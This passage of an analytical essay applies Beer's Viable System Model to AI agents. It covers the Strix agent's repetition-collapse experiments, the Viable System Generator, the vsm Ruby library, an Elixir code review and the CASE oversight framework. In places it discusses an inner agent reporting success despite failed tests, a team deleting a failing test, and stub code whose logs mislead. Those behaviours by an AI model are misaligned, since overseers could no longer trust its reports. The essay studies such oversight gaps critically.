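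Kellogg (2026), in *Is Strix Alive?*, also compares Strix to a whirlpool, which keeps its shape only while water flows through it. Information flows into Strix, which keeps a little of it and loses the rest when the session ends. The essays signed Strix extend this comparison to thermodynamics. Strix (2025), in *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, calls the repetitive state a low-entropy attractor but later identifies it with equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy. Repetitive text has low entropy in the information-theoretic sense, so the thermodynamics is only a metaphor here and doesn't explain the repetitive state.

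The same essay reports the first experiments, which the agent ran on other models. GPT-4o-mini received the prompt "Follow your curiosity. There's no wrong answer" and then 30 turns without further input. It kept proposing topics but took up none of them. The essay gives the collapse fraction, the share of the conversation spent in repetition, as 47 per cent. The figure fell to 34 per cent when the program inserted a persona with values and a purpose, lower than when it inserted the time or descriptions of sounds and weather. If each figure comes from a single run, the difference between 47 and 34 per cent is about four turns. *The Boredom Experiments*, a later account by Strix, also gives the number 0.47, but as the average similarity between consecutive outputs, which is a different quantity.

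According to the agent, Kellogg objected that the persona might help simply by adding words. The next test therefore compared 651 lines of memory from Void, an agent with months of history, with a four-line persona invented for the purpose. Both collapsed at 47 to 49 per cent, no better than GPT-4o-mini without any identity text. They drifted towards different subjects, and Strix concluded that identity shapes collapse but doesn't prevent it. This fits the muffin tin comparison but gives little support to the idea that identity text keeps an agent varied.

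Other variables had larger effects. The early essay credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One with 80 billion parameters stayed varied, while a conventional model with 32 billion fell into converting hours to minutes. The agent then compared two models from the same Qwen3 training run, and the conventional one held up while the mixture-of-experts model repeated itself. *The Boredom Experiments* reports this reversal openly. Strix (2026), in *Collapse Dynamics*, gives these figures for small models:

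| Model | Condition | Runs | Mean collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasons before answering | 3 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answers directly | 3 | 49% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Default | 1 | 0% |
| Ministral-3B | Default | 3 | From 0 to 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No identity text | 12 | 61% |

A stretch counts as collapsed when at least three messages in a row have a similarity above 0.9. With identity text, Llama-3.2-3B either recovered completely or failed completely, and a persona with some memory did worse than no text. In a much larger Qwen3 model, there was no visible difference over 30 turns between inserting identity text every 10 turns, every 20 turns or never.

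Strix's own notes contain a rival explanation for its stability. In *VSM*, Strix attributes collapse to a model reading more and more of its own output, so that each step commits it further to where it started. Strix avoids this by writing down what matters, clearing the context and starting again from selected notes. The test models kept responding to their own output in one growing conversation. Strix could therefore have stayed more varied because its context was cleared, whatever its memory blocks said. None of the comparisons above separates the effect of clearing the context from that of the memory blocks.

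### The Christmas collapse

On 24 December 2025, the first essay stated that Strix did not decay into repetition when Kellogg was away. Strix did so the next day, after Kellogg had doubled its limits and told it to "go wild". According to *Memory Architecture*, it spent thirty consecutive scheduled runs only updating the date in a file.

The essay offers the journal as proof, but the numbers don't match. It lists 27 silent entries over three days, with 20 active ones among them, so it can't show thirty idle runs in a row unless some runs left no entry. The second piece of evidence is the **Vendi Score**, which estimates how many really different items a collection contains. With *n* items, a table of the similarities between them, and λ₁, λ₂, … as the eigenvalues of that table after division by *n*,

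Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

It runs from 1, when all the items are identical, to *n*, when none resembles another. The essay gives 0.38 for 25 December, which is below the minimum, so the agent must have rescaled it. The journal has 15 entries for that day, and 0.38 × 15 is 5.7, which matches the "~6 distinct behavioral modes" in the essay. The score thus seems to be the variety of what the agent wrote about its day, divided by the number of entries. The score for 28 December is 0.94, but small samples reach high values more easily, and the essay doesn't give the number of entries for that day.

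In addition to these figures, Kellogg himself confirms that the agent collapsed. He had been away and had provided little structure, and he concludes that Strix would collapse without him.

The agent's memory blocks, including its persona and values, were in place all through Christmas, and it still did nothing useful with its freedom. *Memory Architecture* nevertheless treats the episode as a demonstration of what happens when the blocks are gone. By its own account, the agent recovered when Kellogg told it to implement the Vendi Score overnight, and it produced 11 pieces of research in the next 12 hours. The evidence supports the essay's practical advice, to keep a queue of concrete tasks, much better than its conclusion about identity. The journal may even have made things worse, because each run starts by reading the last 40 entries, and those could be mostly about updating a date.

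### Wins and pain signals

Kellogg wanted some of Strix's algedonic signals not to depend on him, so the agent can record "wins", such as replies on Bluesky or successful experiments, in a file that it may add to but not rewrite. The program puts the last seven days of wins into the prompt as an extra memory block, which Kellogg calls "synthetic dopamine". The agent is meant to take an empty list as a sign that it is heading in a bad direction.

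The wins file has no denominator, unlike Beer's ratio of actuality to capability, so five successes look the same after ten attempts as after five hundred. The agent also decides what counts as a success. Likes from strangers are better evidence, though they measure only popularity.

Strix's pain signals come partly from a second model call, which checks every message after Strix sends it. If the check finds what Kellogg calls dissonance, such as an idle question that only prolongs the conversation, the program returns a note to Strix, which may then revise its memory blocks. The GitHub notes add a warning about changes the agent has not saved in Git, as well as thresholds on the collapse measures. According to the notes, pain signals must be immediate and later analysis belongs to System 3\*, yet the notes also describe the two-hour timer as an algedonic channel. If a leak were discovered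 just after one run, the timer would not run again for almost two hours. Kellogg says he found these signals difficult to develop, and he says only that the wins "may" reinforce good behaviour.

### The sixth system

According to the GitHub notes, algedonic signals are a route between two existing systems, so they don't form a sixth. A more serious candidate, discussed in the notes on Strix's own site, is the System 6 for self-observation in HC-VSM, a variant of Beer's model for human beings. According to those notes, recursion already provides self-observation, because a person is a viable system inside a family or a team, and Systems 3 and 4 of that larger system observe the person as part of their work.

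The reply is simple, and Beer would probably have accepted it, since he let the observer choose the boundaries. But it makes the claim that there are exactly five systems hard to challenge, because defenders can move any extra function up a level. It also doesn't account for self-observation by someone who is alone, which defenders would have to place inside System 5. Similarly, according to the GitHub notes, System 5 needs a critic that compares actions with goals.

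Applying the argument to Strix puts the observer outside the agent. Kellogg (2026) says in *The Levels of Agentic Coding* that a person and a coding agent together form a viable system. On that view, Kellogg is part of the system that survived Christmas, and Strix may not be viable by itself.

### The Viable System Generator

Hilbert had used Beer's model for years to diagnose organizations, and his experiment, the Viable System Generator, tests whether it can serve as the operating architecture of an AI agent. The project page describes an agent that runs on a schedule, communicates through Telegram and keeps its state in Git, so that each session can continue from the last.

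The agent also produces a podcast, *Viable Signals*. Its show notes (Viable System Generator, 2026) date the experiment to 2025–2026 and give its age in cycles: 298 in the episode of 20 February, 862 in that of 3 March, and more than 1,000 in that of 9 March. The agent averaged about 51 cycles a day between the first two dates, or one every 28 minutes. The counts show that the schedule kept running, but not how much each cycle accomplished. In June 2026, the 9 March episode was still at the top of a listing of the podcast.

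The best documented failure concerns memory. The agent used Mem0, a ready-made tool that extracts facts from text and stores them as labelled links between items. Mem0 had no fixed set of labels and produced 1,812 kinds of relationship. If one link is labelled "works with" and another "collaborates with", a search for the first misses the second. The agent replaced this with a design it wrote with Hilbert, which allows eight types of item and fourteen types of link, and includes beliefs with confidence scores and a check for contradictions. The show notes present this as Ashby's law applied to a database. A fixed vocabulary does attenuate variety, though the same problem is familiar from offices where staff make up their own filing categories.

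Another failure is the "helpful-agent attractor", a return to the trained habit of pleasing the user. The agent reports catching it 7 times in 298 cycles, but the number of times it went unnoticed is unknown. Notes by the Viable System Generator and Hilbert, in *Viable Signals*, summarize an interview that an AI voice agent conducted with Hilbert. He said that a model trained to help loses its motivation when nobody asks for anything, and that the agent became overly enthusiastic about whatever he suggested. In his view, it analysed its surroundings well but struggled to turn the analysis into a long-term strategy for itself. He also saw real initiative, as when it built a site map to make its website easier to find. He thought it could sell things but not create valuable products on its own. He concluded that the experiment "has already worked". These are Hilbert's judgements from watching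 the agent closely, and neither he nor the agent reports a comparison with the same model without Beer's structure.

The agent writes its identity text in a file, which Hilbert corrects and a script checks. According to the show notes, this differs from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, because only an identity that the system can observe and modify gives System 5 the closure Beer wanted. But Hilbert's corrections are also imposed from outside. In another episode, *Why the safest AI agents might be the ones that govern themselves*, the Viable System Generator proposes that people should "govern the governance" because outside rules can't match an agent's variety. This assumes that the agent's internal governance works. An agent's ability to edit its rules isn't evidence that it does, because the agent can also use that ability to damage them.

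### A System 5, or a file that persists

Continuity is easy for an agent to obtain. When another agent asked how it stays itself, the agent in tkellogg (2026) answered that it is "the same structured context being reloaded each time". An ordinary program that reloads its settings has this kind of continuity. Continuity alone is not enough for Beer's System 5, which also has to set a purpose and settle conflicts.

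Both projects reach a similar conclusion, that an agent's description of itself has to be checked. Kellogg relies on Beer's dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does. He writes that the memory blocks may describe the agent as honest, but the logs show whether it is. The Viable System Generator's episode on philosophers concludes that an agent's self-assessment needs independent evaluation. *How to forget* (Kellogg, 2026), a later post on Strix's successor, traces identity to the constant choice of what is worth keeping. This moves System 5 from the stored text to the activity of choosing.

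The logs are more reliable than the memory blocks only when something other than the agent writes them. Git records which files changed, regardless of the agent's own account. Strix writes its own journal, which can be wrong. In a text looking ahead to 2026, Strix says it was unstable six months earlier and collapsing regularly three months earlier. This is hard to reconcile with Kellogg's mid-December account of a new project that had taken a couple of weekends. Reloading a mistaken history every two hours would make Strix's account of itself more consistent but would not correct the mistake.

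Some evidence suggests that the text influences behaviour. The test models moved towards different subjects when given different personas. Kellogg also reports that Lumen, a coding agent he built and runs at work, was busy from the start but became useful and autonomous only after he gave it explicit values of trust, communication and customer centricity. In *Strix Research*, Strix accordingly includes values in the minimum requirements but treats a strong identity as optional. The Lumen case is Kellogg's own before-and-after observation, and he was presumably improving other things at the same time.

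An **ablation**, a test that removes one part of a system and measures what changes, would provide more evidence. *Memory Architecture* announced such studies to find out which blocks matter most. To test System 5, a researcher could make the agent choose between an overdue reminder for Kellogg and its own research, first with the values as written, then without them, and then with the priorities reversed. If the agent made the same choice each time, the values would not be governing it, however accurately Git had preserved them.

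## Nesting agents inside agents

Strix lacks the smaller agents inside it that Beer's recursion would require. In August 2025, the programmer Scott Werner released two Ruby packages that make such nesting possible: vsm, a library for building agents, and airb, a coding agent that runs on it. rbcarleton had already tried this in Ruby in *VSA*, using one type of software agent to represent both a viable system and the smaller systems inside it.

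### What a capsule contains

The building block of vsm is the **capsule**, which holds five roles and a message bus, a shared channel where any part can post messages or listen for them. *VSM — Viable Systems for Ruby Agents*, the library's documentation, describes the roles as follows. The last column gives the closest function in Beer's model.

| Role in vsm | Job | Nearest function |
|---|---|---|
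| Operations | Passes each request to the right tool | System 1 |
| Coordination | Decides whose turn it is and when a turn has ended | System 2 |
| Governance | Applies policy, safety rules and budgets | System 3 |
| Intelligence | Decides what to do next, usually by calling an LLM | System 3 |
| Identity | Holds the purpose and the rules that must always be true | System 5 |

The name "Intelligence" is misleading, because this role reads the conversation and picks the next step, while Beer's System 4 monitors the outside environment. In the dental company, no part of a standard capsule would watch for a competitor's price cut. The library has ten kinds of message, including ones for plans, audits and requests for confirmation, but none for an alarm.

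The smallest example in the documentation has one tool and no LLM. The user types "echo: hello". A port, which connects the terminal to the capsule, posts the text on the bus as a `user` message. Intelligence matches the text to a pattern and posts a `tool_call` with an ID. Operations runs the tool and posts its output, "you said: hello", as a `tool_result`. In a real agent, Intelligence sends the conversation to a model and turns the model's requests into the same kinds of message. A developer can therefore change the model without touching the tools, or test a tool without paying for a model call.

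The echo program has all five roles, although its Identity holds only a name and an empty list of rules. In a larger example, Identity has the rule "stay in workspace", and a sample tool for reading files enforces it in code. The tool works out a file's full path and refuses to read the file unless that path begins with the current folder's path. If the folder is `/work/app`, however, the tool would also read `/work/app-secrets/key`, which is outside the workspace, because that path begins with `/work/app` too. Comparing whole folder names would fix this. A check in code is still firmer than ViableOS's written rules, provided whoever writes each tool remembers to call it.

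Budgets are further from completion. The documentation assigns them to Governance, but its roadmap lists limits on tokens and time as future work. The roadmap may be out of date, since it also lists connections to outside tool servers, and the same document already has instructions for using them.

### What airb could do

According to RubyDoc.info's *airb*, the agent has three tools, which list a folder, read a file, and edit a file once the user confirms the change. It works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It has no tool for running tests, so it cannot check that a program still works after changing it. Werner described the first release as a self-modifying assistant that could learn new abilities, but his later description lists the file operations instead.

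The documentation calls every tool a capsule, but according to RubyDoc.info's *Class: VSM::ToolCapsule*, a standard tool is a plain Ruby object with access to Governance and a `run` method. It does not inherit from the `Capsule` class, which holds the bus, the roles and any child components. None of airb's three tools therefore contains five roles, and airb as released has only one level, like Strix. To add a second level, a developer has to write a full capsule with the tool interface and a `run` method that manages the work inside and returns a summary. The roadmap includes a planner and a tester.

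Werner (2025) released the latest version of vsm, 0.2.0, on 17 September 2025, a month after the last release of airb. In June 2026, BestGems, a site that counts downloads of Ruby packages, showed 970 downloads of vsm and listed airb as the only package that depended on it. Few people seem to have built anything on vsm, which limits what anyone can learn from its use.

### One request through two levels

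Suppose the dental company adds a second capsule, named "patcher", to airb. Patcher has its own model and three tools: one to read files, one to edit them and one to run the tests. The founder types "Make new appointments 30 minutes long".

1. The terminal's port posts the sentence on the outer bus as a `user` message.
2. The outer Intelligence sends it to the outer model, with a list of tools on which patcher looks like any other. The model asks for patcher, and Intelligence posts a `tool_call` numbered A1.
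3. The outer Operations calls patcher's `run` method, which posts the task on the inner bus.
4. The inner model asks to read the settings file (B1), then to edit it (B2), then to run the tests (B3). The inner Operations carries out each request and returns the result.
5. The inner model writes a summary. The outer Operations posts it on the outer bus as a `tool_result` for A1.
6. The outer model answers the founder, and the outer Coordination ends the turn.

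The inner model needs four calls, one for each tool and one for the summary, and the outer model needs two. A single agent with the same three tools would need four calls instead of six. The two extra calls let the outer model read one summary instead of the whole file and test output, which Beer would call attenuation. They are hardly worth making for such a small change, but they could be for a job that involves reading fifty files.

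Step 4 is complicated because airb asks for confirmation before it edits a file. If the inner tool posts its question on the inner bus, the founder won't see it, because the terminal listens to the outer bus. The developer has to write code that passes the question to the outer bus and the answer back. Letting the outer model answer would be easier, but then no human would have approved the edit.

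The summary creates a bigger problem, because if a test fails and the inner model reports success anyway, the outer model has nothing to check the report against. The library can log every event, but the complete sample entry in its documentation records only the time, message type, identifiers and session, not the message content. A log in that form would show that patcher ran the tests, but not whether they passed. The outer capsule would need its own tool for rerunning them, which would be a System 3\*. A developer can easily add one, but the library doesn't require it.

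### An Elixir project and its review

The programming language Elixir is well suited to nesting. Its programs consist of many small processes, including supervisors, which restart other processes when they crash and can also supervise other supervisors. The GitHub project cybernetic-amcp, owned by the user jmanhype, uses these features to build all five of Beer's systems and a version of recursion.

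*VSM Code Archeology Research* (jmanhype, 2026), published on 18 February 2026, reviews code from the same account. It judges whether each system's code is real or a stub, a placeholder that has the right name but doesn't do the work. The review covers more than 30 source files and doesn't say whether a person or a language model wrote it. It is not independent, since it comes from the project's owner, but it is harsh enough that favouritism seems unlikely.

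| Part | What works | What is missing | Share judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Handles messages; detects bursts of errors or successes | Real messages between systems in the Telegram agent | 60% |
| System 2 | Shares out slots so that no task waits for ever | Little reported | 75% |
| System 3 | Limits the rate of requests | Part of the largest file needs a closer check | 70% |
| System 4 | Chooses among LLM providers; remembers conversations | Search by meaning, which uses random numbers | 80% |
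| System 5 | Stores successive versions of policies | Detection of conflicts and gaps between policies | 55% |
| Recursion | Starts and stops child systems | Measurement of the children; their five systems | 30% |

The review treats System 3\* as part of System 3 and gives it no separate percentage. It rates the whole project 55 to 60 per cent real, although its scores for the five systems average 68 per cent, or about 62 with recursion included. It gives no method for calculating the percentages, so they are best read as a ranking. Its conclusion that the program starts also seems to come from reading the code, since the review doesn't mention running it. The program needs a database, a message server and access to an LLM to start fully.

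The rate limiter is the best example of a function that acts on agents regardless of their instructions. System 4 has a budget of 100 tokens (units of permission, not pieces of text) every five minutes. An urgent request uses one token, a normal request two and a low-priority request four. The limiter refuses any request that names an unknown budget. The vsm roadmap leaves limits of this kind for later.

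Recursion is the weakest part of the code. A component called the ResourceGovernor gives each child system a quota of workers and memory, and stops the child after three violations. But the function that should measure the child's use returns a random number, between 0 and 100 for workers. If any number above the quota counts as a violation and violations accumulate, each check on a child with a quota of 50 workers has a 50 in 101 chance of finding one. The governor would then stop that child after about six checks on average, even if it had done nothing. A child with the maximum quota of 100 workers would never be recorded as exceeding it, however many it used.

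The children are also empty. Each has five small modules named after Beer's systems, which set up their initial data and then ignore every message. This code would pass a check that only looked for the five parts at both levels.

Several other stubs are hard to notice because their output looks normal. The function that checks for conflicts between policies always returns an empty list, which a founder would take to mean that there are none. The agent that connects the program to the chat service Telegram logs events for Systems 1, 2 and 4 without sending messages between them, so the log gives the false impression that the hierarchy did the work. Making the unfinished functions stop with an error would have been safer.

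According to the review, a language model almost certainly generated the framework, and a person or later AI sessions then filled in the parts that had to work. The evidence is the framework's uniform structure and the placeholders in its difficult parts. A person in a hurry could produce the same pattern, but the review's explanation is plausible because a model can easily write five more modules with the right names.

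The same document also reviews Jido, another Elixir framework for agents, and rates it much higher. Jido only partly matches Beer's model, and its versions of Systems 4 and 5 are thin, but it has working links between parent and child agents and a large set of tests for them. A developer who wants nested agents may therefore do better with Jido, even though it resembles the Viable System Model less.

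### The five systems in active inference

*The Viable System Model & Multi-Scale Agency*, a 2026 essay, attempts a mathematical account of recursion. Its author wants a theory of agents made of smaller agents, and rewrites Beer's functions in terms of **active inference**, a theory in which agents learn and act to reduce prediction error. The author presents the translation as approximate and isn't sure it's the right one.

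Active inference measures prediction error with a quantity called free energy, for which the standard formula is

F = KL[q(x) ‖ P(x ∣ y)] − ln P(y).

Here x is the hidden state of the world and y is what the agent observes. The agent's current belief is q(x), and P(x ∣ y) is the belief it should hold after observing y. KL measures how far apart these two beliefs are and is zero when they match. The last term, −ln P(y), is the surprise, which is large when the agent's model gives y a low probability.

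Suppose the dental company's coding team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the app has a fault. It expects a test to fail 90 per cent of the time if there is a fault and 10 per cent of the time if there isn't, so the overall probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the test fails, the surprise is −ln 0.18 = 1.71, and the chance of a fault rises to 0.09/0.18, or 50 per cent. If the team still believes 10 per cent, its KL term is 0.37 and its free energy is 2.08. Updating its belief to 50 per cent reduces the free energy to 1.71.

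To lower its surprise, the team has to act. Under the same model, a passing test has a surprise of only −ln 0.82 = 0.20, so the team has a reason to repair the app. It has the same reason to delete the test if its model treats the absence of a failure as a pass.

The essay applies this idea to the five systems. A prior, in the table, is what a team expects before it sees new evidence.

| System | Definition | Symbols |
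|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each team reduces its own free energy | G: the network of everyone in the organization; G₁ to Gₙ: its separate teams; ℰᵢ: the surroundings of team i; ℳᵢ: the team's model of them |
| 2 | A penalty applies when neighbouring teams disagree about something they share | i, j: two neighbouring teams |
| 3 | A model of the whole inside, built from the teams' summaries, sets the teams' priors | ℳ₃: this model; sᵢ: the summary from team i |
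| 4 | The organization selects the model that best explains the history of its environment | ℳ₄: the selected model |
| 5 | The organization fixes its deepest assumptions and its preferred outcomes | P(x̃ ∣ ℳ): assumptions about itself; P(ỹ ∣ ℳ): preferences; x̃, ỹ: states and observations over time; ℳ: the model |

In this version, System 3 works by changing expectations instead of giving orders. For instance, a manager makes the coding team expect an app that runs in 4 gigabytes of memory, and the team then works to make that expectation true. System 5 likewise states what the organization wants as what it would find least surprising. The author doubts that this is enough, because what is and what ought to be seem to be different kinds of thing, but leaves the question open.

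The essay's account of System 2 explains why Beer associated coordination with oscillation. In one simulation, two teams respond to information that is three weeks old, and each corrects the gap it sees by 105 per cent. The swings grow by a factor of 2.7. Growth of that size would take about 20 corrections if each made the next gap 5 per cent larger. The swings die down when both teams follow a published schedule that averages the signals over time, even if neither team gets better at its job.

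A second simulation shows how nesting affects timing. It models 64 people, in four teams and two divisions, as oscillators that each adjust to the rhythm of those they are linked to. Members of a team fall into step after about 20 units of time, teams in the same division after about 60, and the two divisions after about 600. The organization chart could be worked out from these times, but the simulation used that chart to assign the links, connecting 90 per cent of pairs within a team, 12 per cent between teams in a division, and 0.5 per cent between divisions. According to the essay, AI wrote this part in the voice of an invented professor.

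The formal definition of System 2 leaves out both of these effects, as the author admits, because it does not include time. It only rewards agreement. If the coding team thinks the app needs 8 gigabytes and the server team thinks 4, a penalty on the squared difference is 16. The penalty falls to zero as soon as both teams say 6, even if the app needs 12.

The definitions also assume that the base agents exist and have already been identified, as the author acknowledges. One way to identify them might be to look for a **Markov blanket**, a set of variables that carries all the influence between a system and its surroundings. The author suggests that middle managers form one if the head of a company never deals with the staff directly, but does not settle on a method. The choice matters for software because it is unclear whether two LLM agents that run on the same model and read the same memory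 file are two base agents or one. The definitions also require that teams not overlap, which excludes a founder who works at several levels.

System 3 depends on summaries that are "sufficient statistics", a statistical term for summaries that keep everything relevant to the question. Real reports rarely meet that standard. For example, a report from a team that has deleted a failing test does not. Beer's remedy was System 3\*, but the essay has no counterpart to it or to the algedonic channel.

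The most important gap is in the recursion, because nothing in the definitions proves that teams which each reduce their own free energy form a larger agent that reduces its own. In the dental company, the agents that kept raising and lowering the memory limit were each removing what they saw as an error, but together they made the app unstable. Closing the gap would require stating which penalties and summaries produce the larger agent, then proving that claim or demonstrating it in a simulation that could show it to be false.

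### From viability to general intelligence

Fletcher and Khan (2026), of Salford Business School, make the largest claim for nesting in *Pathways to AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and companies tend to choose one that suits their products. Fletcher and Khan therefore propose looking for "artificial multiple intelligences", a range of abilities spread over models, tools, memory, human oversight and institutions.

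They then draw on Beer to argue that a model that writes good text and code is strong in System 1, but that this is little evidence of coordination, control, foresight or identity. They infer from recursion that general capability may be more likely to come from models nested in agents, agents in platforms, platforms in institutions, and institutions in systems of regulation.

As support, they trace familiar faults of language models to missing functions. They attribute flattering the user to a weak System 5, inventing facts to poor communication between Systems 3 and 4, and obeying hostile instructions hidden in a text to weak Systems 2 and 3. Each reading is reasonable, but they give no rule for assigning a fault to a system. Flattery could equally result from System 3 failing to set the right targets. A developer might also reduce it by retraining the model, without changing the organization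 around it.

The weak step in the argument is from surviving as an organization to being generally intelligent, because viability is not enough for general intelligence. Beer's theorem is about viability, and he extended it down to cells. A cell keeps itself alive, adapts and contains smaller working parts, but it isn't generally intelligent. Similarly, a bakery can last a century with skill in little besides baking.

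Viability doesn't seem necessary for general intelligence either. If the company running a model goes bankrupt and another firm starts the same model, the model can solve the same problems as before. Fletcher and Khan nearly concede this when they write that some AI systems may already approach general abilities in limited areas while the companies behind them remain non-viable. They also acknowledge that Beer offers no definition of AGI.

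They could reply that they mean something broader by general capability. Their list of qualities includes safe operation, economic and environmental sustainability, and public legitimacy, as well as the ability to carry skills from one field to another. By that definition, an organization that cannot survive does fall short of general capability. But viability is then part of the definition, and the argument no longer shows that nesting makes a system better at unfamiliar problems.

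A narrower claim could still be true, which is that the same model can do more inside a well-organized system than alone. Werner's library is well suited to testing this, because a developer can replace a nested capsule with the tools inside it and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. To support the claim, the nested version would have to solve more unfamiliar problems than the flat one with the same model and the same number of calls.

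## Matching human supervision to the number and range of agents

When the nested agent in the last section sent its superior a summary instead of a file and test results, somebody still had to decide whether to believe it. A large company may run thousands of agents, and the people responsible for them can read only so many summaries in a day. In August 2026, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron proposed the CASE framework for such companies. The part on human supervision is based on Ashby and Beer. Its central claim is that the supervisors' capacity must keep pace with the range of things the agents can do.

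CASE divides the problem into four layers, each with a theory from a different field. Control theory covers the single agent. The assigned task is the target, and tests and logs show how far the agent has strayed from it. Complex adaptive systems theory covers groups of agents, whose joint behaviour can differ from anything a member does alone, so CASE also calls this the emergence layer. Its main measure is *k*, the average number of further errors that one error sets off. If *k* is 0.8, one error leads to an average of five in all, including the first. If *k* is 1 or above, the average total has no such limit. Supervisory cybernetics covers people and agents working together. Engineering operations covers the whole fleet and gives it an error budget. A fleet that has to get 99 per cent of 10,000 decisions right may make 100 bad ones, and it loses autonomy as it uses up that allowance. The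 layer numbers do not match Beer's system numbers. Layer 3, supervision, includes his algedonic channel and parts of his Systems 3, 3\* and 5. No layer is assigned to watch the outside world, which is the job of his System 4.

### How the supervision layer works

The paper illustrates the layers with an invented incident based on recorded kinds of failure. A company uses thousands of agents for IT support. One of them mistakes a harmless oddity in a login for a stolen password and records this in shared notes. Other agents act on the note, locking accounts and disconnecting computers from the network. The support staff receive thousands of tickets that look reasonable individually but all come from the same mistake.

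**Tiered autonomy** should keep most of that flood away from people. Agents handle routine variation (tier 0), an AI system investigates cases they cannot classify (tier 1), and a person decides the remaining cases (tier 2), with an agreed time limit at each handover. In the incident, the outcome depends almost entirely on tier 1. If the investigator takes the tickets one at a time, it will find that the note justifies every lockout. It helps only if it examines many tickets together and traces where they came from.

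The person at tier 2 receives an **escalation packet** containing the agent's intended task, a score for how far its behaviour departed from that task, a proposed remedy and a link to the full record. The packet is meant to let supervisors work from a model of the agents' behaviour instead of raw logs, following Conant and Ashby's theorem about good regulators. A packet for the incident might report that lockouts are running at forty times the usual rate and propose releasing the accounts, and a supervisor could act on that in a minute. But a program has to compute the score, and if it accepts the note about the password, it may compute a small departure. The supervisor can check the full record, but doing so uses up the time the packet saved. The paper acknowledges that hostile input can corrupt the packets too.

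For severe cases, CASE has an algedonic alert that skips every tier and pages the accountable executive directly, whereas ViableOS allows the alert to go to a guardian agent first. In the incident, an abnormal rate of lockouts would trigger the alert. This is probably the most dependable safeguard in the layer, because an ordinary program can count lockouts without relying on the agents' judgment about the password. But the threshold is hard to set. If the company resets every password one night, the same count will page the executive unnecessarily, and after a few false alarms somebody will raise the limit.

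CASE applies Beer's recursion because one central group would become a bottleneck. Each department supervises the agents it owns, within limits that the company sets. This **federated supervision** borrows only part of Beer's idea, since he wanted every unit to have all five functions. It also works better for failures that are visible within one department than for those spread across the company. The payroll department will notice when its own agent pays somebody twice. In the lockout incident, each department sees a few dozen locked accounts, and only someone with company-wide figures can see that there are thousands.

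Other mechanisms allow intervention. Agents wait for a person's approval only before actions with serious consequences, which is meant to keep approvers from agreeing to everything without checking. Named people have the right to stop a group of agents or the whole fleet, and they practise this in timed drills every quarter. Where possible, the system can reverse an action or compensate for it.

CASE also has the organization measure its supervisors by recording whether they answer escalations on time, how the stopping drills went and how good the approvals are. It takes this idea from second-order cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system under observation, and warns that an unmeasured supervisor fails without anyone noticing. Punctuality is the weakest of the three measures, because someone who approves every request within five seconds has a perfect record. Measuring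 the quality of approvals would expose that person, but the organization has to know which requests should have been refused.

### The required gain

The authors summarize the layer in one inequality:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents).

V is variety, and G is the engineered gain, the factor by which summaries, tiers and automated triage extend what a supervisor can handle. The condition has to hold at peak load, and the authors would block any deployment that fails it. They argue that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially" because human variety is fixed, while agent variety grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their freedom.

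They then let the number of agents, *n*, change with time. Under automated deployment, which they call zero-touch, new agents no longer wait for engineers to release them, so *n* rises as fast as departments ask for more. The required gain becomes

G(t) ≥ V(agents, n(t)) / V(human),

and it grows as the fleet does. The better a company gets at deploying agents, the sooner it outgrows its existing supervision, and the authors conclude that it should fund the two together.

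The direction of this argument is right whenever a new agent adds work for a supervisor. How fast that work grows, and whether unaided people must fail, depends on what V counts, which the paper does not settle. Its more formal statement of the condition has a separate fault.

### A condition that every supervisor meets

The formal version uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 2 bits. With A for the agents' behaviour and O for the oversight system, the condition is

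H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A ∣ O).

H(A ∣ O) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour that remains once we know what the oversight system did. The right side is therefore the mutual information between A and O, which is the amount by which knowing O reduces uncertainty about A. It also equals H(O) − H(O ∣ A). Since H(O ∣ A) is never negative, the right side never exceeds H(O), so every oversight system satisfies the condition, including one that does nothing.

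Ashby's entropy bound looks similar but can rule things out. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he has a disturbance D, a regulator R and an outcome E. The uncertainty about D and R together comes to the same total whichever of them one learns first:

H(D) + H(R ∣ D) = H(R) + H(D ∣ R).

He then assumes that if the regulator's move stays fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(E ∣ R) ≥ H(D ∣ R). This is the entropy version of his rule that no outcome repeats within a column of the table. Putting H(E ∣ R) into the equation gives

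H(D) + H(R ∣ D) ≤ H(R) + H(E ∣ R) ≤ H(R) + H(E),

where the last step holds because learning R cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about E. Subtracting H(R) leaves

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R ∣ D) − H(R).

The last two terms equal the negative of the mutual information between D and R. Ashby therefore subtracts this mutual information from the entropy of the disturbance to get the least uncertainty that must remain in the outcome. CASE compares the mutual information with the regulator's own entropy and does not include the outcome.

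Comparing three supervisors shows the difference. Each watches agents that take one of four equally likely actions, which are the disturbance in Ashby's bound.

| Supervisor | H(O) | H(A ∣ O) | CASE condition | Ashby's minimum for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 2 | 0 ≥ 0 | 2 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 2 | 1 ≥ 0 | 2 bits |
| Approves two of the actions and refuses the other two | 1 | 1 | 1 ≥ 1 | 1 bit |

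All three supervisors meet the CASE condition, and the coin-tosser meets it by the widest margin. Ashby's bound implies that only the third supervisor can reduce the uncertainty of the outcome.

The condition can be repaired by limiting the uncertainty allowed in the outcome. If the company can tolerate at most T bits, Ashby's bound requires H(A ∣ O) ≤ T. If T is 1 bit, the first two supervisors fail and the third passes. The repaired condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a supervisor who approves the two harmful actions and refuses the two good ones has the same entropies as one who does the opposite.

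Ashby's allowance for repeated outcomes carries over to the entropy form. If the allowance is K, the repaired condition becomes H(A ∣ O) ≤ T + K. For office agents K may be large, because an agent can phrase an email in thousands of ways and nearly all of them have the same effect on the reader. Unaided oversight fails mathematically only if the variety left after subtracting K still exceeds what the people in charge can handle, and someone has to show this for each group of agents.

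### What counts as one state

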